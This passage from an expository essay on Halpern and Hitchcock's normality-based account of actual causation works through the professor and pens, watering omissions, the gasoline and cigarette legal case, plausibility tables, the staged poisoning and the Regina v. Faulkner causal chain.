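which is again the equation of the wet forest, and all three variables are actually 1. Each person's action is a but-for cause with a single witness. The professor's is PT = 0, AT = 1, PO = 0, where only the assistant takes a pen. The assistant's is PT = 1, AT = 0, PO = 0, where only the professor does.

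Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the professor's witness is more normal than the assistant's, because the department allows assistants to take pens but expects professors to buy them. People should therefore be more inclined to call the professor the cause, and they are. This comparison only grades the two causes. The exclusion rule also requires comparing each witness with the actual world, which Halpern and Hitchcock do not do for this case.

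The professor passes if leaving the pen is more typical for him than taking it. This requires the rule to outweigh habit, since faculty members in the story typically do take pens. For the assistant, the result depends on whether taking a pen is more typical than leaving it or equally typical. Assistants in the story "typically do take the pens", which favours the first reading. But they are allowed, not required, to take them, and an assistant who leaves the pens alone breaks no rule and surprises nobody, which favours the second.

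| For an assistant, taking a pen is | The assistant's witness, compared with the actual world, is | Verdict on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| more typical than leaving it | less normal | not a cause |
| as typical as leaving it | equally normal | a cause, but a worse one than the professor |
| less typical than leaving it | more normal | a cause, incomparable with the professor unless breaking a rule counts as the greater departure |

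If it is more typical for the assistant to take a pen than not to, the account denies that the assistant caused the problem, which fits the original mean rating of −1.2. But it cannot explain why the assistant's rating rose when the rule was removed. The assistant's witness differs from the actual world only in what the assistant does and in the resulting problem, so the professor's status does not affect whether the account excludes that witness. And if taking pens is also typical for professors once nothing forbids it, the account implies that nobody caused the problem.

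If the two options are equally typical, the rise in the assistant's rating makes sense. While the rule is in force, the assistant's witness ties with the actual world and the professor's is more normal than both. Without the rule all three worlds tie, so the professor's witness is no longer more normal than the assistant's. The professor's rating should fall for the same reason, leaving the two roughly level, which is what happened. However, the assistant then also counts as a cause in the original story, where participants on average disagreed. Halpern and Hitchcock can treat that disagreement as a weak inclination to call the assistant a cause, but their account doesn't specify how weak an inclination must be before people say no.

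The analysis also requires the norm to be settled before anyone judges causes. The department's policy meets this condition, because we can tell that the professor broke it without knowing whether he caused the problem. A norm such as "don't cause problems" would not, because we would have to decide whether he caused the problem to tell whether he broke it.

### Habit and permission

Halpern and Hitchcock let both rules and frequencies shape the normality order, but the pens experiments give less support to frequencies than to rules. Sytsma and colleagues varied whether assistants and professors as groups usually take pens, and this made no significant difference to the causal ratings, with or without the rule. When they varied the habits of the two individuals, people were more likely to say that a character caused the problem if he usually took pens than if he rarely did, which is the opposite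 of what the account suggests. The assistant received a significantly higher mean rating than the professor even when the assistant had permission and usually took a pen, while the professor broke the rule but seldom took one.

If typicality means what is usual for the person, the habit should have made the assistant's action less of a cause. Sytsma and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people who say an agent caused a bad outcome mostly mean that the agent is responsible for it, and that a habitual jaywalker seems more to blame for an accident than an occasional one. A modeller could reproduce the ratings by ranking a habit of taking pens as worse conduct than a single lapse, but the order would then reflect blame rather than what one would expect to happen.

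Livengood, Sytsma and Rose, in *Following the FAD*, reach a similar conclusion from a case with the same equation, in which a computer crashes because two employees, only one of whom has permission, log in at once. They find that Halpern and Hitchcock's account does not match ordinary judgments in several variations of the case. They propose keeping the formal apparatus but dropping typicality, so that only norms about what people may or should do determine the order.

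The wording of the question also matters. Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, used a version of the story that never states outright who took a pen. Agreement that the professor "caused the problem" averaged 5.32 out of 7 when he broke the rule and 3.70 when he did not. Agreement that he "took a pen" averaged 5.82 and 5.97 in the same two cases, a difference well within chance, although taking something is also a way of making something happen. They suspect that the norm affects the word "cause", which speakers often use to assign responsibility, more than causal thinking in general. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because two people contributed to the shortage but only one took any given pen. The finding is less damaging to Halpern and Hitchcock than it would be to most theories, since they regard actual causation as a specialised notion for assigning responsibility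 after the fact.

In all these cases, something went wrong. *Normal Causes for Normal Effects*, a paper on ordinary causal judgments, argues that accounts like this one systematically fail when the effect is normal, because people do not always focus on abnormal events.

### Four views of the neighbour

The flowers that died while a neighbour failed to water them have no settled verdict for the account to match. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, N be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers and D be 1 if they die:

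D = min(H, 1 − N).

In the actual world, H = 1, N = 0 and D = 1. The witness for the weather is H = 0, N = 0, D = 0, where the weather is cool and the flowers survive. The witness for the neighbour's omission is H = 1, N = 1, D = 0, where the neighbour waters them.

Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish four positions on whether such omissions are causes. Beebee and Moore say they are not, while Lewis and Schaffer say they are. Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a secondary status, and Sarah McGrath holds that an omission is a cause only if the person was supposed to act. Each position corresponds to a way of ordering the three worlds by normality.

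| Omissions are | Order of worlds | What killed the flowers |
|---|---|---|
| never causes | cool ≻ actual ≻ watered | the weather alone |
| secondary causes | cool ≻ watered ⪰ actual | both, but the weather is the better cause |
| always causes | cool ≡ watered ⪰ actual | both equally |
| causes if they breach a duty | watered ⪰ actual with a duty; actual ≻ watered without one | the weather, and the omission only if there was a duty |

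The order for "never causes" comes from always treating an absence as more typical than a positive event. This requires telling the two apart, which is not always possible. For example, Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath has done something or has failed to breathe. The order for "secondary causes" follows from the default guideline if hot weather is atypical and watering is exactly as typical as not watering.

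Halpern and Hitchcock say that people who treat omissions as full causes could accept essentially the same order as those who give them secondary status, but with a much smaller gap between the cool world and the watered one. A normality order has no gaps of different sizes, so it can express this view only by making the two worlds tie, as in the table. On this view, if the neighbour's omission counts regardless of duty, so do the omissions of all the neighbours whom nobody asked, just as the 99 unassigned doctors would count in the hospital.

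McGrath's position avoids this. A promise, a standing agreement between neighbours or the sight of wilting flowers that would take a minute to water can each make the world where the neighbour waters the flowers at least as normal as the actual one. If she had no obligation and nobody could have expected her to help, perhaps because she was away too, the actual world is more normal and her omission doesn't count as a cause. Jonathan Livengood asked about a neighbour who has agreed to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable, so that she ought to water them but probably won't. Halpern and Hitchcock guess that people would find her just as blameworthy but less of a cause, and would attribute some of the causation to the homeowner for picking her. Representing that judgment would require another variable for the homeowner's choice.

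The four orders may not capture what the philosophers disagree about. Moore holds that causes are events, meaning changes in the state of something, and that a failure to water is not an event. He would presumably say the same in a village where neighbours always water each other's flowers. To represent his view there, a modeller has to call watering atypical even though everyone does it. The order then matches his verdict but not his reason, which is about what counts as an event rather than what is normal in the village.

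That flexibility worries Halpern too, because a modeller can defeat any claim that A caused B by choosing an order that makes the actual world more normal than every witness. He looks for independent grounds for an order in the law and in psychological research on what people treat as normal. If a seat belt falls short of the legal standard and breaks, it can count as a cause of a death. If it meets the standard but breaks under extreme force, the blame falls on the circumstances of the crash. Contracts set norms for the parties who sign them, and in injury cases courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done.

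### A spill and a cigarette

Legal standards matter most when a second person's act comes between the first person's act and the harm. Anne negligently spills gasoline, Bob throws a cigarette into it, and a fire starts. The law treats Anne's act as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he threw the cigarette maliciously, because a later agent's deliberate act, like a very improbable event, relieves the earlier agent of causal responsibility. Halpern and Hitchcock take the doctrine from Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* and the facts from a 1910 case against a railroad company.

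Their model has six variables. AN is 1 if Anne is negligent and AS is 1 if she spills the gasoline. BC is 1 if Bob is careless, in the sense that he does not notice the gasoline, and BM is 1 if he is malicious. BT is 1 if he throws the cigarette, and F is 1 if there is a fire. The context fixes AN, BC and BM, and the other equations are

AS = AN
BT = max(BC, BM, 1 − AS)
F = min(AS, BT).

The term 1 − AS means that Bob throws his cigarette anyway if there is no gasoline. This assumption does not affect the results. Negligence, carelessness and malice are atypical, so AN, BC and BM are typically 0.

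Suppose first that Bob is careless. Anne's negligence and Bob's carelessness are both but-for causes. In the best witness for Anne's negligence, she is not negligent, no gasoline spills, and Bob's cigarette lands harmlessly. In the best witness for Bob's carelessness, the gasoline is on the ground, but he notices it and keeps his cigarette. Each witness contains only one of the two faults, so each is strictly more normal than the actual world and both causes are admissible.

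Grading them means comparing Anne's fault, which remains in Bob's witness, with Bob's fault, which remains in Anne's. The default guideline would leave the witnesses incomparable, but Halpern and Hitchcock see a special reason to rank them here. The law grades *mens rea*, the guilty mind, from reasonable conduct through negligence and recklessness to the intention to do harm, and Halpern and Hitchcock treat more culpable states of mind as less typical. They rank Bob's carelessness as the most typical of the three faults, Anne's negligence next and Bob's malice last.

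| Bob is | Fault left in Anne's best witness | Fault left in Bob's best witness | Better cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| careless | Bob's carelessness (more typical) | Anne's negligence (less typical) | Anne's negligence |
| malicious | Bob's malice (less typical) | Anne's negligence (more typical) | Bob's malice |

The ranking reverses even though Anne does the same thing in both cases. As with the assistant and the pens, how highly one person ranks as a cause depends on how badly the other behaved.

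The reversal does not fully match the legal doctrine, under which Anne is not a cause if Bob was malicious. On this account she is still a cause, but a worse one than he is. The exclusion rule cannot rule her out, because her witness removes her negligence and the spill and fire that followed from it, and so is more normal than the actual world however wicked Bob is. Reaching the legal verdict would require a threshold, so that a cause stops counting when a rival is sufficiently better, but an order without distances cannot define "sufficiently". Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to explain why people hesitate to trace an insurance executive's suicide back to a match that set fire to a ship, and there too the distant cause becomes weaker but remains a cause.

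The ranking has better support when Bob acts on purpose than when he is careless. Malice is worse than negligence on any legal scale, which is enough to make Bob the better cause when he acts on purpose. But the scale has no separate category for the carelessness of someone who fails to notice gasoline, and that could itself be negligence. If it is, the two best witnesses tie when Bob is careless, and Anne and Bob are equally good causes of the fire. Malice would still make Bob the better cause, but this would not be a reversal, since Anne would not have ranked above him when he was careless.

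## From typical values to an order on whole worlds

Excluding causes and grading them both require an order on whole worlds, but people start with opinions about particular things, for example that lightning rarely strikes or that assistants may take pens. Halpern and Hitchcock call a single variable's value typical or atypical and reserve "normal" for comparisons between worlds. The modeller has to construct a normality order from typical values, which takes more choices than the cases so far have suggested.

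### What makes a value typical

For Halpern and Hitchcock, a value can be typical for several reasons. It may be a default, which is what we assume when we know nothing further. If we learn only that Tweety is a bird, we assume that Tweety flies, and we drop the assumption on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A value may also be characteristic of a kind. In this sense, "birds typically fly" means that flight is part of our idea of a bird, not just that most birds fly. Frequency counts too, since "normal" can mean average or most common.

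But "normal" can also mean conforming to a norm. Some norms are moral, like the norm against lying even when it is legal. Others are laws, or policies such as a company's rule that absent employees need a doctor's note. Norms of proper functioning, such as the one for dams, also count, although a faulty engine violates no moral norm. Defaults can also come from physics. In Newtonian mechanics, an undisturbed body keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed, and Hitchcock, Menzies and Tim Maudlin have each developed the idea that a system's default is what it does when left alone.

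These are different things, so putting them into a single order needs a justification. Halpern and Hitchcock offer a psychological one. Assuming that birds fly is a useful default because most birds do, so defaults and frequencies tend to agree. Rules and frequencies can differ, since most people may break a rule, but Halpern and Hitchcock think that people use each as a stand-in for the other. Experiments by Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people are often poor at statistical reasoning and rely on shortcuts, and asking how people ought to behave is an easy shortcut to guessing how they do behave.

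Confusing what is typical with what is right can do harm. Less than a hundred years ago, schools often forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if everyone should do what most people did. Halpern and Hitchcock think the ease of this mistake shows how naturally we move between the two senses of "normal". In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, they conjecture that both senses affect causal judgments in roughly similar ways, and they leave the word "deliberately ambiguous".

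This explains why people mix up frequencies and rules, but not how to rank worlds when the two conflict. When Professor Smith takes a pen, for example, he does what is usual for faculty members but breaks the rule. Halpern and Hitchcock mention the mixing of different kinds of typicality as a reason to allow incomparable worlds, so a modeller might leave Smith's two options unranked. The world where he leaves the pen alone is then incomparable with the actual world, so it can't be a witness, and the model implies that Smith did not cause the shortage. To match the participants who said that he did, the modeller has to decide that the rule outweighs the habit, which the account does not require. Halpern and Hitchcock leave the relative weight of rules and frequencies to further experiments, and some later formalisations represent the two separately.

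### What the guideline leaves open

Once the modeller has settled what is typical for each variable, the rough guideline ranks one world as more normal than another if at least one variable takes a more typical value in the first world and none takes a less typical value.

The guideline depends on the assumption that variables typically obey their equations, which ensures that the consequences of typical events are typical too. This assumption also prevents the modeller from counting one atypical event several times. Forest fires are rare, but a fire is expected once lightning has struck dry wood, so only the lightning counts as atypical.

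The guideline is less helpful when the typical value of one variable depends on the value of another, as when a doctor typically treats Billy only if the hospital has assigned him to Billy. It also doesn't explain how a special reason for ranking two worlds should affect the ranking of all the others. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* addresses both problems, although Halpern and Hitchcock wrote it to solve a different one, which is that a normality order seems far too big for anyone to have in mind.

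Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a doctor whose patient has a bad headache. The doctor considers only five things, each either present or absent: stress, constricted blood vessels in the brain, aspirin, a blow to the head and the headache itself. The headache may depend on the other four, which have 16 possible combinations, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible equations for the headache alone and 2^80 possible sets of equations for all five variables. The variables also give 2^5 = 32 worlds, which have 32! possible strict orders, or about 2.6 × 10^35. Allowing ties and incomparable worlds adds many more orders. Specifying one set of equations and one strict order takes close to 200 bits.

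The number of bits needed to store the order grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 50 variables the doctor would need roughly 50 × 2^50 bits, or about seven petabytes. This matters because Halpern and Hitchcock want their account to describe how people actually judge causes, and people can't be consulting an order of that size.

### Tables in place of lists

The same difficulty arises in probability theory, where Pearl's Bayesian networks are the standard solution. A Bayesian network is a graph with arrows to each variable from its parents, the variables on which it directly depends. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a whole world is the product of one entry from each table. For 50 two-valued variables with at most three parents each, the tables need at most 50 × 8 =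 400 numbers, whereas listing the probability of every world takes about 10^15.

The saving relies on independence. Once we know the values of a variable's parents, learning about any other variable that is not one of its effects must not change its probability. The same idea shortens the equations, since an equation for a variable with few parents has few cases. Even an equation with many parents may have a simple formula. In an election with 11 voters there are 2^11 = 2,048 ways to vote, but the winner depends only on whether a candidate has at least six votes.

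A normality order contains no numbers to multiply, so Halpern and Hitchcock replace probabilities with plausibility values. These are more abstract. Some are higher than others, and some pairs are incomparable. Earlier work by Nir Friedman and Halpern allows them to turn any normality order into a plausibility measure that a network can represent. The conditional probability tables become conditional plausibility tables, and an operation written ⊗ replaces multiplication. Unlike in probability, Pl(X = 1), the plausibility that X is 1, does not determine Pl(X = 0), so the tables have to list both.

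In practice the modeller uses the tables to build the order. Halpern and Hitchcock compare this to a lawyer arguing that a defendant's match caused a forest fire. She argues that nobody could have foreseen a lightning strike, that lighting a fire at that time of year broke the law, and that a fire was the expected result. Each argument concerns one variable, and together they fill in the tables without the jury having to rank worlds.

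Two default rules make the tables shorter still. Both apply unless the modeller states otherwise:

- Normal Causality. If all of a variable's parents are endogenous, then any value that agrees with its equation has a plausibility d⁺, and any value that violates the equation has a lower plausibility d⁻.
- Minimality. The plausibility values of one variable are incomparable with those of another.

Minimality resembles the principle of indifference in probability theory, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Plausibility values can be incomparable, so minimality is more cautious and leaves such possibilities unranked instead of treating them as equal.

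Minimality applies only between variables. The modeller still decides whether one value of a variable is more typical than another. For the election won by 6 votes to 5, the modeller states, for each of the 11 voters, that voting for one candidate is as typical as voting for the other. These statements make all 2,048 voting patterns equally normal, as the sensible verdict requires.

### Lightning and arson

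In the dry forest, where either spark is enough, the default rules reduce the whole extended causal model to three lines:

F = max(L, ML)
Pl(L = 0) > Pl(L = 1)
Pl(ML = 0) > Pl(ML = 1)

Lightning and arson are both atypical, and the fire typically obeys its equation. Let l⁺ and l⁻ be the plausibility values for no lightning and lightning, m⁺ and m⁻ those for no arson and arson, and f⁺ and f⁻ those for the fire obeying and violating its equation. Four of the eight worlds obey the equation for F:

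| Night | ML | L | F | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | 0 | 0 | 0 | m⁺ ⊗ l⁺ ⊗ f⁺ |
| lightning alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | m⁺ ⊗ l⁻ ⊗ f⁺ |
| arson alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | m⁻ ⊗ l⁺ ⊗ f⁺ |
| lightning and arson | 1 | 1 | 1 | m⁻ ⊗ l⁻ ⊗ f⁺ |

The other four have the same sparks but the wrong outcome, such as a fire that nothing started, and f⁻ in place of f⁺.

Minimality rules out comparisons between values of different variables, so we can compare l⁺ only with l⁻, m⁺ only with m⁻ and f⁺ only with f⁻. One world is therefore at least as normal as another if its value for every variable is at least as typical, as in the guideline. The quiet night is more normal than all the others, and a night with both lightning and arson is less normal than a night with only one of them. The night with lightning alone and the night with arson alone are incomparable.

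A modeller may want to rank those two nights as well. Suppose she thinks that arson is more atypical than lightning, perhaps because it is a crime, and that the absence of arson is more typical than the absence of lightning. The last two lines of the model then become

Pl(ML = 0) > Pl(L = 0) > Pl(L = 1) > Pl(ML = 1).

The modeller has to state separately that arson is less plausible than lightning and that the absence of arson is more plausible than the absence of lightning. With probabilities, the second judgment would follow from the first, but with plausibility values it does not. Together, the two judgments make the night with lightning alone more normal than the night with arson alone.

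The choice between the two orders makes no difference to the causes of the fire in the dry forest, because the lightning and the match have the same witness, the quiet night. It matters in the wet forest, where the fire needs both the lightning and the match. The witness for the match is a night with lightning alone, and the witness for the lightning is a night with arson alone. In the first order these witnesses are incomparable, so neither cause is better. In the second order the match has the more normal witness, so it is the better cause.

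The second judgment is easy to overlook in the example of Anne, who spills gasoline, and Bob, who throws a cigarette. Halpern and Hitchcock rank Bob's carelessness as more typical than Anne's negligence, and conclude that the world with only Bob's fault is more normal than the world with only Anne's. But the world with only Bob's fault also contains a careful Anne, and the world with only Anne's fault contains an attentive Bob. Unless Anne's being careful is at least as typical as Bob's paying attention, Minimality leaves the two worlds incomparable, and neither person is the better cause. A scale of guilty states of mind does not include this judgment, but it is easy to add, for example by treating both kinds of good conduct as equally typical.

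### A factor used twice

Comparing two worlds means comparing products of plausibility values. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's rule, a₁ ⊗ a₂ ⊗ a₃ ≤ b₁ ⊗ b₂ ⊗ b₃ if and only if for every factor aᵢ there is some factor bⱼ with aᵢ ≤ bⱼ. The rule lets several factors on the left be matched with the same factor on the right. This causes no problem in the first forest order, since each factor is comparable only with values of its own variable, but it gives a wrong result in the second.

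The quiet night, m⁺ ⊗ l⁺ ⊗ f⁺, is at least as normal as the night of lightning alone, m⁺ ⊗ l⁻ ⊗ f⁺, since l⁻ < l⁺ and the other factors are the same. But the rule also makes the lightning night at least as normal as the quiet one. The quiet night's m⁺ and f⁺ have identical partners in the lightning night, and its l⁺ can have m⁺ as its partner because m⁺ > l⁺. So the two nights come out equally normal, although lightning is atypical and the nights otherwise differ only in the resulting fire.

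If the chance of arson is 1 per cent and the chance of lightning is 10 per cent, the quiet night has probability 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 and the lightning night has probability 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. The rule would rank the two nights as equal, even though the quiet night is nine times as probable.

The tie also changes a causal verdict. Suppose the night was quiet and the forest survived. The absence of lightning is a but-for cause of the survival, and its only witness is the night with lightning alone. The account should exclude this cause, since the absence of lightning is typical. But if the two nights tie, the witness passes the test and the absence of lightning counts as a cause. The absence of arson still does not count as one, because nothing in a world with arson can match m⁺.

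The repair is to require a one-to-one matching, in which each factor on the left has its own partner on the right. The quiet night's m⁺ must then pair with the lightning night's m⁺, since no other factor there is as high. That leaves only l⁻ or f⁺ as a partner for l⁺. Since l⁻ is lower and f⁺ is incomparable, the match fails and the quiet night is strictly more normal, as it should be. The four nights that obey the equation now run from quiet, through lightning alone and arson alone, to both sparks, with no ties. The matching also agrees with probability whenever the plausibility values are probabilities, because multiplying true inequalities between positive numbers gives another true inequality.

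Halpern and Hitchcock's own worked example uses the rule without one-to-one matching, so the missing condition is not just a slip in stating the rule. They infer that the night with lightning alone is more normal than the night with arson alone because one value in the first world, no arson, is more typical than both values in the second. Their conclusion still holds with one-to-one matching, but it then requires both of the modeller's judgments. The absence of arson must be more typical than the absence of lightning, so that m⁺ can match l⁺, and lightning must be more typical than arson, so that l⁻ can match m⁻.

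### Two bodyguards stage a poisoning

The default rules have exceptions, and the most instructive is Hitchcock's staged poisoning, in which the poison goes in only because the antidote is already there. Halpern and Hitchcock tell it with a second bodyguard in the friend's role. Let A be 1 if the antidote goes in, P be 1 if the poison goes in (the reverse of the earlier coding) and VS be 1 if the victim survives. The equations are

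P = A
VS = max(A, 1 − P),

and all three variables are actually 1. The witness for the antidote is A = 0, P = 1, VS = 0, in which the poison goes in without the antidote and the victim dies.

Many people deny that the antidote caused the survival, because the only threat to the victim came from the antidote. The account gives that verdict only if the witness is not at least as normal as the actual world. But if the typical values are no antidote and no poison, the witness is more normal, because A has a more typical value there than in the actual world and P has the same value in both. The antidote then counts as a cause.

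Halpern and Hitchcock answer that this misjudges what is typical for P. The second bodyguard's action depends on the first's, so we should rank the ways P might depend on A rather than the values of P alone.

| The second bodyguard's intentions | Poison if the antidote is in | Poison if it is not | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| benign | no | no | highest |
| deceitful | yes | no | middle |
| murderous | yes | yes | lowest |

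In the actual world he behaves as a deceitful man would, but in the witness he poisons a drink that contains no antidote, which only a murderous man would do. The witness is therefore more typical with respect to A but less typical with respect to P, so the two worlds are incomparable and the antidote is not a cause.

The plausibility tables are enough to rank ways of depending, even though a world records values and not intentions. We can give each value of P the plausibility of the most typical way of producing it. Adding no poison then has the highest plausibility whether or not the antidote is in, adding poison after the antidote is less plausible, and adding poison without the antidote is the least plausible.

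This table breaks the Normal Causality rule, because under the equation P = A it would be typical to add the poison after the antidote. Oddly, the rule alone would have given the right verdict here. P violates its equation in the witness but satisfies it in the actual world, so P is less typical in the witness and the worlds are again incomparable.

The exception is needed for the case of the assassin with a backup. If we leave out the variable for the backup's readiness, the equations are B = 1 − A and D = max(A, B), where A now stands for the assassin's poison, B for the backup's and D for the death. In the witness for the assassin's poisoning, neither poisons the drink, so B violates its equation. Normal Causality would make this witness incomparable with the actual world, and the assassin would not be a cause of the death. To avoid this, Halpern and Hitchcock treat B = 0 as typical whatever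 the assassin does, since people don't typically poison drinks. The witness is then more normal than the actual world, so the assassin is a cause.

In both stories, the modeller has to consider the people involved as well as the equation. The witness for the assassin's poisoning requires only that a potential murderer do nothing, whereas the witness for the antidote requires a man who meant no harm to commit murder.

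### Putting the exceptions into new variables

Another way to treat the staged poisoning is to add a variable I for the second bodyguard's intentions, which is 0 if they are benign, 1 if deceitful and 2 if murderous. The equation for P becomes P = f(A, I), where f is 0 when I is 0, A when I is 1, and 1 when I is 2. Higher values of I are less typical, and P can now typically obey its equation. The antidote is still not a cause, because every witness for it has a flaw that the actual world lacks. Either the bodyguard is murderous, or he is at worst deceitful and the drink is poisoned without the antidote, which violates the equation. A variable for the backup's readiness plays the same role in the assassin's story, where it allows a witness that violates no equation.

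Halpern and Hitchcock conjecture that whenever a variable typically violates its equation, one can add variables so that the equations are typically obeyed and the normality order stays the same. They note that the new variables may not stand for anything real.

The obvious way to construct such a variable is to give it one value for each way the original variable could depend on its parents. With one two-valued parent there are four: always 0, always 1, the same as the parent, and the opposite of the parent. The variable I has all of these values except the last, under which the bodyguard would add poison only when there was no antidote.

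The construction quickly becomes unwieldy as the number of parents grows. The doctor's headache variable has four parents, so the new variable would need 65,536 values, one for each possible equation. Ranking all of these by typicality would lose the compactness that the default rules were meant to provide. A modeller is better off adding a variable only where it corresponds to something people recognise, such as a bodyguard's intentions, Professor Smith's willingness to obey the ban on taking pens, or the strength of a dam that holds in heavy rain.

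### Ranks in place of tables

In 2008 Halpern assigned worlds numerical ranks, with higher ranks for less normal worlds. These ranks form a ranking function, under which "if p then typically q" is true when q holds in all the lowest-ranked worlds where p holds.

Halpern applied this to the staged poisoning, in a version where a bodyguard's friend, Buddy, adds the poison. Hitchcock had written an equation making the antidote a cause of the poison, and Halpern doubted that people would accept this. He argued that the antidote only created circumstances in which Buddy was willing to act. He preferred to express the connection as a statement about normality, that Buddy doesn't normally add poison if there is no antidote. The world with poison and no antidote is therefore less normal than the world with both, which is enough to exclude the antidote as a cause. If Buddy were a real assassin, poison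 alone would be more normal than poison with an antidote, and the antidote would be a cause.

In Halpern's version, the verdict depends on a single comparison, which has to be specific to Buddy. Halpern's sample ranking for coffee drinkers in general gives rank 1 to poison alone and rank 2 to poison with an antidote, the reverse of the order he needs here. Halpern and Hitchcock's later version keeps Hitchcock's equation and puts the judgment about character into the table for P.

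Ranking functions can use the same tables, with addition in place of ⊗. Suppose lightning adds 1 to a world's rank, arson adds 2 and a violated equation adds 3. A quiet night then has rank 0, a night with lightning and a fire has rank 1, a night with arson and a fire has rank 2, and a night with both sparks and a fire has rank 3. A fire on a night without any spark also has rank 3, so it is exactly as normal as a fire that lightning and an arsonist started together. If a violation adds 4 instead, the fire without a spark becomes less normal. Whatever numbers the modeller picks, she has to compare these two worlds, even though she may have no opinion about them, whereas plausibility tables let her leave the pair unranked.

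In exchange, numbers provide distances between worlds, which a normality order lacks. With ranks one could say that the weather is a much better cause of the flowers' death than the neighbour's failure to water them, or that a malicious act outranks a negligent one by enough to relieve the earlier agent of responsibility. The modeller would then have to justify the sizes of the gaps as well as their direction.

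### Could the order replace the equations?

Halpern and Hitchcock derive most of the normality order from the equations, whereas Huber derives the equations from ranking functions. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that Normal Causality makes something like this possible. If a variable is always most plausible when it obeys its equation, one can recover the equation from the plausibility table by picking the most plausible value for each setting of the parents.

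The exceptions prevent this. In the table for the second bodyguard, the most plausible value of P is 0 whether or not the antidote is in. An equation read off that table would therefore set P = 0, and he would never add poison, although in the story he does. Professor Smith taking the banned pen is the same kind of exception. Huber briefly discusses cases where normality and causal structure seem to diverge, and recommends giving more weight to the economy of a single structure than to intuitions about what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that a theory of actual causation needs the divergence, so more than intuition is at stake. They also doubt that a single structure would be any shorter, because the default rules leave little to write down.

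Their last argument is about evidence. An experimenter can test an equation by intervening on its variables, but no experiment can confirm that faculty members ought to buy their own pens. If one order contained both kinds of information, people who disagreed about it might be disagreeing over what would have happened or over values, and we could not tell which from the order.

Their conjecture about added variables, however, supports Huber's view. If one can always add variables until every equation is typically obeyed, then there is always a model without exceptions, in which one can derive the equations from the order. Halpern and Hitchcock can reply with their own caveat that the added variables may not correspond to anything in the situation. If the order yields the right equations only with the help of invented variables, the modeller still needs to know the equations in order to invent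 those variables.

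## How the account changes with the definition of cause beneath it

The exclusion rule and the ranking of causes both work on witnesses, and the 2005 definition is only one way of finding witnesses. Halpern and Hitchcock describe their additions as a recipe for many other definitions of cause, and they expect it to treat the standard cases in much the same way under each. The recipe fits any definition that establishes a cause by finding a world where neither the cause nor the effect occurs. But the verdicts carry over less well, and they change most under a definition Halpern published in 2015.

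### Hall's reductions

Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the recipe with Ned Hall's 2007 definition. On that definition, X = x is a cause of φ in context u if changing X would turn φ from true to false in some other context u′ that Hall calls a reduction of u. Roughly, each variable in a reduction either keeps its actual value or takes its default value. The witness is the world that results from changing X in u′. One can then require this world to be at least as normal as the actual one, and rank causes by their best witnesses as before.

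For the assassin with a backup, the situation in which the backup was never ready is a reduction, and if the assassin then holds back too, the victim lives. This is also the best witness under the 2005 definition, so the recipe gives the same verdict under both definitions. Hall's definition rules out the unneeded antidote as a cause before anyone compares worlds for normality, because poison in the coffee would be a new departure from the default, so no reduction contains it.

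Halpern and Hitchcock expect their treatment of legal causation to be the one exception, and a footnote cites the example of Anne's gasoline and Bob's cigarette. But that example holds under both the 2005 and 2015 definitions, because both permit the best witness for each fault. The legal example that does depend on the 2005 definition is about a fire on a ship.

### A match, a cask of rum and a suicide

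In Halpern and Hitchcock's telling of *Regina v. Faulkner*, an Irish case of 1877, a lit match ignited a cask of rum aboard a ship. The ship burned, its insurer Lloyd's lost a large sum, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. His widow sued, and the court ruled that lighting the match was not a cause of his death in the legally relevant sense. The reported case was a criminal prosecution of a sailor who lit the match while stealing rum, so the suicide and the widow's claim seem to be later additions. The story is still a useful test, because people hesitate to call the match a cause of the death, although the death would not have happened without the match.

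The context fixes five variables. ML is 1 if someone lights the match, R if there is rum nearby, FM if there is further flammable material, LI if Lloyd's insures the ship and EU if the executive is mentally unstable. The other four are 1 if the rum ignites (RI), the fire destroys the ship (SD), Lloyd's suffers a loss (LL) and the executive kills himself (ES):

RI = min(ML, R)
SD = min(RI, FM)
LL = min(SD, LI)
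ES = min(LL, EU).

All nine are actually 1, and Halpern and Hitchcock take 0 as the typical value of the five that the context fixes.

We can show that the loss caused the suicide under the 2005 definition by putting ML, R, FM and LI in W and setting them all to 0. If LL is also 0, the executive lives, which satisfies AC2(a). If LL is 1, he dies whatever values those four variables take, because ES depends only on LL and EU, so AC2(b) also holds. The witness is a world with no match, rum, fire or insurance, where the only unusual thing is an unstable executive.

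The match has no witness as normal as this. We cannot set the rum to 0, because a match without rum would not have led to the suicide, and AC2(b) would fail. The same goes for the other conditions, so the best witness for the match removes the match and keeps all four. Halpern and Hitchcock compare only the match and the loss, but the same reasoning grades the two links between them:

| Event | Unusual conditions left in its best witness (2005 definition) |
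|---|---|
| someone lights the match | rum, flammable material, insurance, instability |
| the rum ignites | flammable material, insurance, instability |
| the fire destroys the ship | insurance, instability |
| Lloyd's suffers a loss | instability |

Each row has one fewer condition than the row above, so each event is a better cause of the suicide than the previous one. The match is still a cause, because its witness is more normal than the actual world. The legal scholar Michael Moore had argued that causation weakens along a chain in this way.

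On this analysis, the weakening depends on how many unusual circumstances the chain requires. The number of links and the distance in time don't matter in themselves. Halpern and Hitchcock connect this to what David Lewis called sensitive causation. Lewis imagined writing a letter of recommendation that wins one candidate a job. This displaces a series of other applicants, and as a result two strangers meet and have a child, who later dies. He held that the letter was a cause of the death, though the connection depended on an elaborate set of conditions.

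### Only actual values

The good witness for the loss exists because the 2005 definition lets us set the match and the rum to values they did not have. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, withdraws that permission. AC1 and AC3 stay as they were, and a single condition replaces AC2:

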